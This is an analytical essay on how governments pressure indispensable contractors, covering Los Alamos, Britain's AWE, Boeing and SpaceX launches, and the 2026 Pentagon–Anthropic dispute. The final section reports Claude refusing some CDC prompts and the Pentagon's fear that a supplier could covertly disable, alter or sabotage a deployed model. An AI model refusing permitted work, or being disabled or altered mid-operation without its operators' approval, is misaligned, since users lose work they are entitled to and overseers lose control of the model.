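The threat soon weakened. The operator needed a rating of 80 percent to earn another year on its contract, but it received 68 percent for the financial year ending in September 2012. An NNSA official granted the year anyway. Nuclear Watch New Mexico, the campaign group that uncovered the waiver through a lawsuit, describes it in *More WIPP Fallout* (2014). Congress then required NNSA to report any future waivers, which the group believes put a stop to them.

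In February 2014 a drum of plutonium waste from Los Alamos burst in an underground dump in New Mexico, contaminating 21 workers. The laboratory had treated the waste by an unapproved method. The dump stayed closed for almost three years, and GAO put the cost of recovery at hundreds of millions of dollars.

NNSA took away $21.8 million of the operator's fee because of poor ratings, then another $35.3 million under a clause that covered serious failures. The operator kept $6.25 million for work it had done for other customers. It could have earned $63.4 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Los Alamos lab contractor loses $57 million over nuclear waste accident* (2015). NNSA also refused to grant another contract year and cancelled one that the operator had already earned.

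The contract shows how unusual that year was. These are the fees for the department's own work, in millions of dollars.

| Financial year | Most the operator could earn | What it earned | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 73.3 | 58.2 | 79% |
| 2012 | 66.5 | 51.6 | 78% |
| 2013 | 59.5 | 51.9 | 87% |
| 2014 | 57.2 | 0 | 0% |
| 2015 | 55.7 | 38.0 | 68% |
| 2016 | 61.3 | 54.8 | 89% |

The $57 million was a heavy loss for the operator but covered only a fraction of the damage. The operator probably lost more from the contract ending early. The contract could have lasted until 2026 but expired in 2018 because the operator missed its safety requirements from 2012 to 2015. At the maximum fee for 2018, about $44 million, the eight lost years would have brought in up to $350 million. But the operator would have had to perform well every year to earn that much, and a manager in 2012 might not have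 worried much about losing a fee in 2019.

For fiscal year 2014, the National Nuclear Security Administration could take away almost all of the Los Alamos operator's fee while the same scientists went on looking after the same warheads. Its *Los Alamos National Security, LLC Fiscal Year 2014 Performance Evaluation Report* (2014) rated the operator's operations "Unsatisfactory" but its weapons work "Very Good", since the laboratory had met all 127 of that year's main weapons milestones. Louis XVI, by contrast, could not take away the General Farm's lease without endangering his own credit.

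The threat weakened again towards the end. From October 2016 the contract made 80 percent of the fee fixed, up from 30 percent, and the most the operator could lose through poor performance fell from $42.9 million to $8.9 million. By then the operator probably had no more contract years to win either. Although the total fee on offer also fell by more than a quarter, the government had given up most of its leverage over an operator that would run a plutonium facility for another two years.

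NNSA invited bids for the next contract in October 2017 and received four. In June 2018 it chose Triad National Security, whose members are the University of California, the Texas A&M University System and Battelle, a non-profit research organisation. None of the losing bidders protested. NNSA extended the old contract by a month to complete the handover, and Triad took over on 1 November.

NNSA told Congress that the competition had cost about $14.8 million, including both operators' transition costs, and that lower fees would save $76.1 million over ten years. It reported no disruption to the laboratory's work. The saving depends on Triad staying for all ten years. GAO noted that NNSA had left out expected improvements in safety culture, which officials had called a main reason for competing the contract. NNSA also dropped the system of earned years and gave Triad a five-year term, with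 five one-year options for the government to extend it.

### Did the threat reach the University?

The University has been part of every team that has run Los Alamos, though the government has changed the contract terms and the University's partners. It went from sole operator to one of four partners, and then to one of three when Bechtel and the two other companies lost the contract in 2018.

Abraham may have wanted this outcome. He admired the University's science but disliked its business management, and a competition let him keep the science while bringing in others to manage the business. On this view the threat worked, because the University, which had never needed partners, accepted three. But its partnership with experienced industrial companies later caused the waste accident.

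Another possible explanation is that only a few organisations can credibly offer to run a nuclear weapons laboratory. The Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 23 No. 09* reported that about half of the department's 2015 spending on contracts of this kind went to operators that had faced no competition or had been the only bidder. Los Alamos drew more competition in 2018, with four proposals, but a bidder without the University would have had to persuade officials that it could keep attracting scientists to a remote part of New Mexico.

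The government also never excluded the firms involved. The National Academies noted that all four owners of the Los Alamos company also owned the Livermore company, along with Battelle. In the year of the waste accident, NNSA gave the Livermore company 87 percent of its performance fee and another contract year, according to Creedon's *Lawrence Livermore National Security, LLC, DE-AC52-07NA27344, Fiscal Year 2014 Performance Fee*. This was fair to Livermore, which had done well, but it meant that the owners could lose at one laboratory and keep earning at the other.

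The Livermore result suggests a more basic problem with the design. Keeping a laboratory's workforce makes its operator easier to replace, but it may also mean that the replacement changes little. Nearly the same owners got very different results at two laboratories in the same year, so much of the difference must have come from the sites, their staff and their managers. When the government replaces only the operator, it keeps many of the habits that caused trouble. The 2006 operator inherited 58 known problems, and the widely reported security breaches at Los Alamos soon after the handover followed years of warnings about cyber security.

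### Britain takes over the operator

Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment designs, makes and maintains the country's nuclear warheads. The government put it under private management in 1993. In 1999, after a competition, the government awarded a 25-year contract to a consortium, AWE Management Limited. By 2020, Lockheed Martin owned 51 percent of the consortium, and Serco and Jacobs owned 24.5 percent each.

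In July 2019, almost six years before the contract was due to end, the Ministry of Defence used one of its clauses to start considering what should follow it. On 2 November 2020 the ministry gave notice that it would end the contract early, in June 2021. It did not accuse the consortium of breaking the contract. Lovegrove (2020), the ministry's top civil servant, told Parliament that it had used a "Termination for Convenience" clause, which did not require it to prove fault. The defence secretary, Wallace (2020), even credited the existing arrangements with bringing stability.

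The ministry ended the contract to get a simpler relationship with the establishment, more freedom to change the warhead programme and more direct control of its risks, some of which the contract had been supposed to pass to industry. It also wanted to stop paying for private management. The defence minister Jeremy Quin told Parliament that there would be no more fee or profit payments and no penalty for ending the contract (Quin (2020), in *AWE*).

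The saving could be considerable. LBC's *MoD renationalises UK nuclear warhead manufacturing in blow to Serco* reported dividends of £82 million for the previous year, when the contract was costing the ministry between £900 million and £1 billion a year. The dividends were therefore about 8 or 9 percent of the contract's annual cost, although some of them may have come from earlier profits. At Los Alamos, the maximum fee was 3 or 4 percent in most years.

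The handover was simpler than the American one because a permanent company, AWE plc, employed the staff and held the nuclear site licences. The consortium only owned its shares and supplied its management. On 1 July 2021 the ministry acquired all the ordinary shares. According to the Ministry of Defence's *AWE plc* (2021), the company kept its legal identity, staff, licences and contracts with other parties. A new contract with the ministry replaced the one with the consortium, and the ministry appointed a new board.

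The owners had little to threaten in return. They couldn't take the staff, the designs or the licences with them, and Serco, which depends on government contracts, had good reason to leave politely. It had expected to earn about £17 million from the establishment in 2020. Serco told investors in *AWE to transfer under direct management of MoD* (2020) that the ministry had informed it of the decision on the Friday night before the announcement, and it promised to help with a smooth transition. The consortium's contract contained terms for ending it, and its owners left without any penalty payment, whereas the Niger company's shareholders had received £865,000 for giving up a charter that had no such terms.

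In July 2022, however, the ministry guaranteed the company's main pension scheme, so taxpayers now bear that risk. Public ownership has not improved the establishment's accounts either. According to the UK Defence Journal, auditors qualified the ministry's accounts for 2024–25 partly because it could not produce evidence for many of the establishment's projects, which it valued at £6.13 billion. About £1.5 billion of this was for old projects whose recorded value had not changed for years, so some of the problems may date from when the private consortium ran the establishment.

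### Sites that the state does not own

The ministry was in a much weaker position with the defence company BAE Systems, in another part of the same nuclear programme. BAE owns the Barrow shipyard, where it builds Britain's nuclear submarines, and holds the nuclear licence for part of the site. Six weeks after the ministry dismissed the managers of the warhead establishment, Lovegrove wrote to Parliament that the ministry had no intention of changing the ownership of Barrow. If it fell out with BAE, it would have to buy the yard or build another one, and transfer or replace the licence and workforce.

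At Devonport, where the navy maintains its submarines, the ministry considered buying the dockyard back from the engineering company Babcock but found the cost "financially prohibitive". It can still bargain over prices and award new contracts there, but Babcock knows it cannot easily be moved out of its own dockyard. At Rosyth, the ministry handed over a dockyard to a contractor in 1987 and sold it ten years later. In 2015 it agreed to pay up front in exchange for more predictable overheads and a smaller long-term liability. Lovegrove thought this agreement worked well for taxpayers and gave the ministry a lot of influence, so a state that doesn't own the assets can still get decent terms, though it has to get them from the owner.

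A government that owns the land may still depend on the firm that works there. Rolls-Royce makes submarine reactor cores at Raynesway, on a site it leases under its contract with the ministry, but it holds the nuclear licence and employs the people who know how to make the cores. The ministry does at least try to own the designs. Firms usually own the inventions they make under British defence contracts, and the government gets a licence to use them. For nuclear work, though, the ministry generally insists on ownership, partly because new designs build on ones that already belong to the Crown.

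## Military space launch: Boeing in 2003 and SpaceX in 2025

Private firms design, build and own the rockets that carry American military satellites, so the United States buys launches much as Britain buys submarines from BAE. In 2003 the Air Force had a second rocket firm and used it to punish Boeing. In 2025 President Donald Trump threatened to end SpaceX's government contracts, but officials who reviewed the contracts reportedly concluded that the government could not do without most of them.

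### Why so few firms can do it

The Space Force, which took over military launches from the Air Force after 2019, buys nearly all of them through a single programme (Albon, 2025, *Space Force issues $13.5 billion in contracts to 3 launch firms*). It uses only certified rockets for the most valuable satellites, which might take years to replace. To be certified, a new rocket has to fly a set number of times and satisfy the military's engineers.

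United Launch Alliance (ULA), a joint venture of Boeing and Lockheed Martin, won certification for its Vulcan rocket in March 2025 after years of delay. In May a general told Congress that ULA still had work to finish before Vulcan could fly its first mission under the programme, according to Breaking Defense's *Amid Trump, Musk blowup, canceling SpaceX contracts could cripple DoD launch program*. *ULA's Vulcan mishap underscores U.S. "launch crisis"* (Novelly, 2026) cites figures from the research firm Quilty Space showing that established rocket makers typically missed their target for a first launch by two to four years. New firms average fewer than three launches a year in their first five years.

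Satellites also have to fit the rocket. *A New Era for Space Launch?* (Dominik, 2026) explains that builders often book a launch years ahead because a satellite is easier to design when they know the launch conditions. Changing rockets late can mean redoing some of that work, but the switch can be quick if the satellite is a familiar type and both rockets are ready. In 2025 the Space Force moved a navigation satellite from Vulcan to SpaceX's Falcon 9 and launched it about three months later, a record.

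A rocket also needs a suitable launch site. Satellites that pass over the poles, as many spy satellites do, usually launch from Vandenberg in California, where a rocket can fly south over open ocean. Most others launch from Cape Canaveral in Florida. A firm with a pad on only one coast can therefore compete for only some launches. In 2003 the Air Force expected that converting an existing Vandenberg pad for a larger rocket would cost $200 million.

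### Boeing and the 25,000 pages

In the 1990s the Defense Department wanted newer, cheaper rockets and ended up backing two, Boeing's Delta 4 and Lockheed Martin's Atlas 5. The Air Force agreed to give each company $500 million towards development, according to the U.S. Department of Defense. Officials wanted "assured access to space", meaning a second rocket would be available if the first failed. The funding also supported a rival supplier years before the government needed one in a dispute.

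The Air Force divided the first 28 launches in October 1998 and gave Boeing 19 of them. Boeing may have had help from a former Lockheed engineer it had hired the year before and from about 25,000 pages of Lockheed's internal documents that it held during the competition. According to *Pentagon strips 7 launches from Boeing Delta 4 rocket* (Ray, 2003), Boeing told the Air Force in June 1999 that it had two documents, which it said were not critical. It reported two boxes of additional documents in April 2002 and disclosed a total of ten boxes a year later.

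On 24 July 2003 Peter Teets, the under secretary of the Air Force, announced Boeing's penalty (U.S. Air Force, *AF announces Boeing inquiry results*, 2003). He took seven launches that Boeing had already won and gave them to Lockheed, which amounted to a partial early termination. He also disqualified Boeing from three launches in the next round and suspended three of its space units and three former employees from new government contracts, a narrow exclusion.

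| Launches assigned | Boeing | Lockheed Martin |
|---|---|---|
| Original split, 1998 | 19 | 9 |
| After two cancellations and Lockheed's decision not to build a West Coast pad | 19 | 7 |
| After the Air Force moved seven | 12 | 14 |
| With three more from the second round | 12 | 17 |

Ray valued the seven launches at $1 billion, or roughly $143 million each. Teets could take them away because Lockheed had a working rocket and wanted the business. But he left Boeing with 12 launches and said he hoped it could soon compete again. Taking those too would have left Lockheed as the Air Force's only supplier, with no rival to turn to if the Air Force later needed to threaten Lockheed.

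The West Coast was Boeing's strongest position. Lockheed had decided not to build a pad at Vandenberg, giving up two launches, and a clause in Boeing's contract made the Delta 4 the only rocket of the new generation that could fly from there. Teets ended that exclusivity by letting Lockheed convert an older pad and assigning the company five launches from Vandenberg, starting in 2005. Lockheed would finance the conversion, and the Air Force would pay to use the pad. This was probably the most useful part of the penalty in the long run, because it reduced the Air Force's dependence on Boeing as well as costing Boeing money.

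### Waivers

Until the new pad was ready, the Air Force needed Boeing at Vandenberg. On 30 September, less than ten weeks after the suspension began, it gave Boeing a new contract to launch a spy satellite from there in 2005. *Air Force Awards Final EELV Buy II* (U.S. Marine Corps Forces, Pacific, 2003) calls the award a "compelling need exception", since no other contractor in the programme could fly the mission. Teets stressed that Boeing was still under suspension.

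Under *Subpart 9.4* of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for federal purchasing, suspension usually lasts while an investigation or court case is under way, whereas debarment runs for a set period, generally no more than three years. An agency may not award new contracts to a suspended or debarred firm unless the head of the agency finds a compelling reason. Existing contracts can continue, but the agency may not add work to them, extend them or use an option for another term without a written finding of the same kind. For a firm on a short contract with options, suspension therefore works as a refusal to renew.

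The agency that needs the service decides whether to grant the waiver, so a firm that is the only possible supplier can expect to get one.

Boeing received three waivers during its suspension, which brought it launch contracts worth more than $100 million, according to Scott Amey's *Suspension and debarment*. Amey works for the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group that wants tougher treatment of large contractors. He reports that officials privately defended two of the waivers by saying that starting again with another firm would have cost taxpayers money and taken years.

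The suspension also hurt the Air Force. In December 2003 it bought a launch from Lockheed without competition because Boeing was ineligible (U.S. Air Force, *Officials announce EELV contract award*, 2003). The next month, Pentagon officials expected the third round of contracts to slip to April or May (Spacetoday.net, *Boeing suspension delays EELV procurement*, 2004). That round covered more than 20 launches and was initially valued at about $2 billion.

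Teets had suggested that the suspension might end within months. It lasted 20 months, until 4 March 2005, and was the longest ever for a major defence contractor, according to Jablonski's *Air Force lifts Boeing suspension*. Boeing repaid the Air Force $1.9 million for the cost of its review and agreed not to charge it for legal costs arising from the misconduct. Boeing also accepted a retired general as an outside compliance officer. The Air Force could reinstate the suspension if Boeing was indicted or new evidence appeared. Teets welcomed having two launch systems again.

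The Air Force could do without Boeing for ten launches but needed it for a few others, and it punished the company accordingly. It had also suspended only units in Boeing's rocket business, so Boeing could keep selling the government everything else it made.

### Too big to debar

Large contractors seldom face even this much. In 2005, Amey counted about 43,000 people and businesses on the government's list of excluded parties, none of them a large contractor. In his most striking example, the General Services Administration, which buys services for other federal agencies, lifted its suspension of the telephone company MCI in January 2004 while federal investigations were still going on. The government's long-distance contract with MCI was three days from expiring, and lifting the suspension allowed the government to extend it.

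Dependence may not be the only reason large firms are missing from the list. Officials deciding on debarment must consider whether the firm has cooperated, paid what it owes, disciplined those responsible and set up ethics training. A large company can afford to do all of this, as Boeing did. A small one may not be able to, and the agency it supplies can also replace it more easily.

The phrase "too big to debar" comes from an argument about foreign bribery in Stevenson and Wagoner's *FCPA Sanctions*. Their example is BAE Systems, which paid about $400 million in fines in March 2010 for corrupt practices abroad. The federal government declined to debar BAE because of the possible side effects, and over the following year awarded it contracts worth more than $6 billion. They concluded that the United States should spread its business among more contractors, so that firms would believe prosecutors'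 threats of debarment.

In *A House of Cards Falls* (2012), Tillipman replied that debarment is not supposed to punish anybody, and the rules do require agencies to use it only to protect the government. On this reading, a waiver for an indispensable firm is not a failure, since barring the only company that can launch a satellite would protect nobody. But agencies do not always talk about suspension that way. When Teets announced Boeing's suspension, he said he hoped that "all contractors will take note". He wanted suspension to work as a deterrent, but it is a poor one for firms the government needs, because the rules include an exception for them.

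Partial debarment, which Global Anticorruption Blog's *Is the "Too Big to Debar" Problem a Problem?* (2015) discusses, might make the threat more credible. An agency would bar a firm from the work that others can do and keep buying the rest. This resembles Schelling's advice to divide a large threat into small ones, and it is roughly what the Air Force did to Boeing. The agency still needs another supplier for the work it takes away.

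### The two rivals become one firm

Within two months after Boeing's suspension ended, Boeing and Lockheed announced that they would combine their rocket businesses. Both had found fewer commercial customers than they had hoped, and neither was making much money from competing with the other. The Federal Trade Commission allowed the plan in October 2006, after the Defense Department argued that the merger's benefits to national security outweighed the harm to competition. The joint venture, United Launch Alliance (ULA), began work that December, with each parent owning half. The two companies also dropped their lawsuits over the stolen documents.

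After the merger, the Air Force still had two rockets, the Delta 4 and the Atlas 5, so if one had a technical fault, the other could fly. But it could no longer punish Boeing as it had in 2003, when it moved a $143 million launch from Delta to Atlas and Boeing lost the whole contract. Because Boeing now owned half of both rockets, the same move would have cost Boeing nothing.

Amey reported in 2005 that some officials who worked on suspensions blamed the consolidation of the defence industry for limiting the government's options. The rocket merger, which the Defense Department supported, bears them out. The department may still have had good reason to support it. If neither company was making money, one might have left the business, and the Air Force could have ended up with one rocket as well as one firm.

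ULA's monopoly of the largest military launches lasted until 2015, when the Air Force certified SpaceX's Falcon 9. SpaceX had sued the Air Force the year before for the right to compete. In 2020 the Space Force chose ULA and SpaceX as the only two firms eligible for its main launches from 2022 to 2027, so it again had two suppliers with different owners. However, Congress had banned the Russian engines in ULA's Atlas 5 from the end of 2022, and ULA was also retiring the Delta. ULA's share of the work therefore depended on its new rocket, Vulcan, which was running late.

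### June 2025

Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, began attacking Trump's budget bill just after leaving his post as a senior adviser to the president. On 5 June 2025 Trump wrote that the easiest way to save money was "to terminate Elon's Governmental Subsidies and Contracts". He was threatening early termination across every agency, and did not claim that SpaceX had broken a contract. Musk replied that SpaceX "will begin decommissioning its Dragon spacecraft immediately". The Philadelphia Inquirer's *'Such ingratitude'* prints both posts.

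Dragon was then the only American spacecraft able to take astronauts to and from the International Space Station, under a NASA contract worth about $5 billion, so Musk's counter-threat targeted something NASA could not replace. But carrying it out would have lost SpaceX that contract and given every other government customer a reason to look for other suppliers. The counter-threat therefore probably wasn't credible, and Musk withdrew it the same day. It still reminded NASA that a determined owner could cut off a service the agency depended on.

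Trump repeated his threat more mildly on 6 June, telling reporters, "We'll take a look at everything." Accounts of what the government did next come mostly from unnamed sources. Reuters' *White House reviews SpaceX contracts as Trump-Musk feud simmers, sources say* reported that the White House had told the Defense Department and NASA to gather details of SpaceX's contracts, worth about $22 billion, so that Trump could retaliate quickly if he chose to. One source called the exercise "political ammunition". According to Investing.com's *Trump officials reviewed SpaceX contracts, found most too critical to cut* (2025), the Wall Street Journal reported in July that the General Services Administration had asked the Defense Department, NASA and other agencies on 9 June for "scorecards" listing the value of every SpaceX contract and any viable competitors.

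| Claim | Who stood behind it |
|---|---|
| Trump threatened to end Musk's contracts and subsidies | Trump, in public |
| SpaceX would retire Dragon, and then would not | Musk, in public |
| The White House had agencies collect details for possible retaliation | Four unnamed people, to Reuters |
| Agencies had to fill in scorecards | Unnamed people, to the Journal |
| Most of the contracts were too important to cut | Unnamed people, to the Journal |

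A White House spokesperson told Reuters only that the administration was committed to a rigorous review of all bids and contracts. NASA promised to keep working with its industry partners, and the Defense Department did not respond.

The two news organisations also gave different purposes for the review. Reuters' sources described preparations for retaliation, while the Journal, in the passage that Political Wire's *Trump Aides Found Most SpaceX Contracts Were Vital* (2025) quotes, described a search for waste. The purpose affects how strongly the result shows dependence. Officials looking for waste might well have left useful contracts alone, but if they were looking for a way to punish Musk and still kept most of the contracts, the dependence must have been severe.

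Public figures make the reported finding plausible. SpaceX carried out 138 of the 145 American launches in 2024. In April 2025, two months before the quarrel, the Space Force said it expected to split its most demanding launches for the coming years between SpaceX (28), ULA (19) and Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company (7). ULA's Vulcan rocket had yet to fly a mission under the programme, and Blue Origin's New Glenn was not yet certified. The Space Force had also recently moved two navigation satellites from Vulcan to SpaceX's Falcon 9 because Vulcan was late, so in practice SpaceX was the alternative to ULA.

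Officials were right to use the scorecards to ask what else the government could use, but they sent them out four days after the president had made the threat. In 1833 Amos Kendall visited the state banks before Jackson took the government's deposits away from Biddle's bank. If Trump's officials had also checked the alternatives first, they would have learned privately that the threat was weak, but instead SpaceX could read about it in the Journal.

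The government still seemed able to reduce SpaceX's role in Golden Dome, Trump's planned missile shield, and Reuters reported that Pentagon officials were considering this. The government did not yet rely on SpaceX for that system, so it could give the work to another company without interrupting anything.

### The rivals falter

The Space Force's alternatives to SpaceX weakened over the next year and a half. In February 2026 one of Vulcan's solid rocket boosters malfunctioned on a Space Force mission. The satellites still reached their orbits, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *ULA's Vulcan Gets USSF Payloads to Orbit Despite Another SRB Anomaly* (2026), but a similar fault had occurred in 2024, and Vulcan stayed on the ground for nine months. In October, SatNews' *Space Force Reassigns Six National Security Launches to SpaceX Amid Vulcan Grounding* (2026) reported that the Space Force had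 given six more launches to SpaceX, whose contracts Trump had earlier threatened to take away.

Vulcan flew again on 15 November with 40 internet satellites for Amazon, and the mission failed about ten minutes after launch. It was the first mission ULA had ever lost, according to Aviation Week's *ULA's Vulcan Rocket Is Grounded For Third Time*. New Glenn had exploded on its launch pad in May, and Blue Origin hoped to fly it again in January 2027. New Glenn still needed more flights for certification.

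SpaceX was planning to give up the rocket that the military relied on. Musk wrote in August 2026 that it made sense to shift production to Starship, the company's much larger new rocket, once Starship was flying reliably several times a week. In 2025, 122 of Falcon 9's 165 flights carried satellites for Starlink, SpaceX's own internet service (Dinner 2026, *Goodbye, Falcon 9*). According to Dominik, SpaceX had stopped taking Falcon 9 bookings for dates after 2028, though it already had bookings into the 2030s. Starship's system for releasing satellites was designed for Starlink's wide, flat ones, and the rocket had so far reached only low orbits. SpaceX expected to build a version for other customers' satellites but had not announced what it would look like.

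A threat not to renew Falcon 9 launches would therefore have worried SpaceX less in 2026 than in 2025, because the company itself wanted to stop flying the rocket. The Space Force had more reason to worry about SpaceX leaving. It said it used several providers so that retiring one rocket would not affect national security, and it expected to launch its missions in the coming months.

Other customers also compete for the same rockets. Amazon, for example, needs Vulcan for its satellites. Before Vulcan's failure, Quilty Space had projected a shortage of around 150 medium and heavy launches through 2030, with 2028 the worst year. A rival supplier with a full order book is a weaker alternative than its technical record suggests, because the government would have to outbid or displace another customer to use it.

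### Did the failed threat produce alternatives?

Most of the government's effort to find other suppliers came before the quarrel. The Space Force opened its less critical launches to competition in June 2024 (Albon, 2024, *Space Force picks three firms to compete for $5.6B in launch contracts*). It also made awards to three firms in April 2025 and approved two smaller companies, Rocket Lab and Stoke Space, to compete for the less critical launches, both before Trump's post.

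In July 2026 the Space Force added Impulse Space and Relativity Federal to the list of eligible firms (Novelly 2026, *Space Force adds two startups to military's growing list of national security launch providers*). This followed the failed threat but extended an existing scheme. NASA plans to carry crews on Boeing's Starliner, launched by Vulcan, in the space station's last years, a plan Dominik links to the expected retirement of Dragon. Musk's counter-threat may have made NASA keener on a second spacecraft, but Dragon's planned retirement would be reason enough.

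Before the quarrel, the Air Force had also gained a new way to refuse work to space contractors. Dickinson Wright, a law firm that advises contractors, warned in *The Air Force "Contractor Responsibility Watch List"* (2025) that poor performance on one contract could put a company on a list that blocked its future contracts and options. The firm called this effectively a debarment. The list makes it formally easier to refuse a company work, but it does not give the Air Force another rocket to use.

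New rockets take so long to develop that eighteen months is too short to judge whether Washington learned from the episode. Still, the firms available in 2026 came out of programmes from 2024 and earlier, which were meant to make launches cheaper and protect against technical failure. Abroad, the search for alternatives was more openly a response to SpaceX itself. The European Union recommended in March 2025 that it develop its own satellite providers, and Semafor's *SpaceX keeps NASA key contracts following Trump spat* (2025) attributes the wider search to Musk's unpredictability.

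SpaceX bought Musk's AI developer, xAI, in February 2026 and later sold shares to the public. Dominik writes that AI projects, including data centres in orbit, account for most of SpaceX's valuation. The Pentagon excluded another AI developer, Anthropic, in 2026 without putting any launches at risk. Excluding xAI would put it in a dispute with the company that launches its satellites.

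## The Pentagon and Anthropic, 2026

In early 2026 the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, and the Trump administration tried to stop every federal agency and defence contractor from dealing with the company. Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without a human decision. Its two-year agreement with the Pentagon dated from July 2025 and had about sixteen months left, so this was an early termination followed by an exclusion, as with Boeing in 2003, though the exclusion went much further. The government carried out its threat against Anthropic, whereas Trump had threatened SpaceX's contracts the year before and then kept most of them.

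### How the military came to rely on one model

Most of this history comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which presents it as undisputed. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, a general-purpose language model, in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon also used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, on platforms run by Anthropic's partners. According to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean news report based on the BBC's, Claude sorted and analysed intelligence inside the Maven Smart System, a data platform from the software company Palantir.

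The government vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it to support Top Secret projects. In June 2025 Claude received high-level security approval for unclassified work. In July the Pentagon agreed to pay Anthropic up to $200 million over two years to bring AI into its operations, and in August the company announced a deal to supply all three branches of government. Rivals would have had to go through similar checks. A company that applied for clearance on the day the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, and waited as long as Anthropic did, would receive it in August 2027.

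Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, negotiated with Anthropic and later wrote the memo that justified excluding it. In September 2026 he said that, apart from the dispute, it had been a mistake that "the Pentagon was solely reliant on one model" (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He pointed out that the leading model changes every month, so any single supplier might fall behind. The Air Force had paid for a second rocket years before its quarrel with Boeing, but the Pentagon had no such backup for its classified AI work.

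### Two restrictions

Anthropic had already loosened its rules for the military. By January 2026 they allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. The main remaining limits were on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude Gov and had no technical means of enforcing the limits.

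In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform for unclassified work. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put similar wording into every contract for AI services. Anthropic agreed to give up most of its restrictions but kept two.

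On weapons, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough when a mistake could be so grave. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes it possible to watch Americans in ways that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more about them than the user intended. A promise to obey the law would not have met his objection to surveillance, because he thought the law was out of date.

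The Pentagon argued that the government should decide how the military fights, within the law, and that no supplier should have a veto. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had suggested that the Pentagon call them in real time if it needed an exception. A commander could hardly do that during an attack. Michael also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned a software supplier about Claude's use in a military operation. Amodei confirmed that Anthropic did not object to that use, but such a question would naturally worry officials who had only one model. The commercial version of Claude had also refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.

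The Pentagon's case was probably stronger on weapons, where a delay of minutes could get people killed, than on surveillance of Americans, where there is usually time to ask a lawyer or a court.

### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He also said that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses".

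Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would immediately label it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. Alternatively, he might declare it essential to national security under the Defense Production Act, which can compel companies to supply the government, and make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the label and added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. Two days later the Pentagon's chief information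 officer gave its components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which follows a later appeals court opinion, dates this order to 6 March.)

The label rested partly on a law Congress passed in 2010 because it feared foreign adversaries would sabotage the military's information systems. The law lets the defence secretary keep a supplier out of sensitive systems. It does not let him bar a supplier from other agencies or forbid contractors to do business with that supplier, so it did not authorise much of what Hegseth had threatened.

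On the morning of 4 March, Michael was still trading contract drafts with Amodei. He wrote "I think we are very close here" on the same day that Anthropic received the letter designating it a risk. The government was still bargaining after carrying out its threat, which suggests that some officials hoped the label would persuade Anthropic to agree. But a punishment already imposed is a poor bargaining tool unless the government can offer to lift it, and Hegseth had called his decision final.

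### Essential and dangerous at once

Hegseth's two threats seem to contradict each other. Using the Defense Production Act would have implied that the country needed Anthropic, while the supply-chain label implied that it could not trust the company. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the case in California, concluded that the Pentagon did not believe Anthropic would sabotage its systems. Anthropic pointed out that the government was demanding up to six more months of service from a company it called a danger.

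A government can need a product and distrust the firm that controls it. Musk's threat in June 2025 to retire the Dragon capsule was alarming because NASA needed it. An official who feared that Anthropic might cut off Claude during a war had a good reason to replace it, but removing it overnight would have caused the same disruption. An official who believed both that the military needed Claude and that Anthropic might withdraw it would likely choose a phase-out.

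The danger Michael described is harder to reconcile with compulsion. In a four-page memo, he warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that a deployed model does not change and that the company cannot access it, alter it or shut it down. The government offered no evidence to the contrary and stopped relying on this claim, arguing instead that Anthropic might hide a flaw in a future version. A company under legal compulsion would have at least as much reason to do that, so using the Defense Production Act would have made this danger worse.

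Compelling Anthropic to supply the model would also have helped the Pentagon less than it seemed. The Pentagon already had the current Claude Gov, and only a contract prevented the two uses. It still needed a supplier willing to keep improving the model on its terms, and a court order is a weak way to get good research. Competing models were overtaking each other every month, so a reluctant supplier would soon have fallen behind. The threat to compel supply was therefore probably not credible beyond a short emergency, and the government did not carry it out.

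Amodei could also infer from the talk of compulsion that replacing Claude would hurt the Pentagon, since a buyer with equally good alternatives has no need to compel a supplier. But he could not infer that Hegseth would back down, because the Pentagon might still prefer a painful switch to a contract with restrictions. The contradiction between compelling Anthropic and excluding it seems to have hurt the Pentagon more in court than in negotiations. To use the 2010 law, Hegseth had to find in writing that excluding Anthropic was necessary and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. Lin cited the talk of compulsion and Michael's email as evidence that the fear of sabotage was not genuine.

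*Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a June presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, addressed the same fear by barring all AI suppliers from disabling, degrading or modifying a model that troops depend on unless the government approves.

### Seven months to leave

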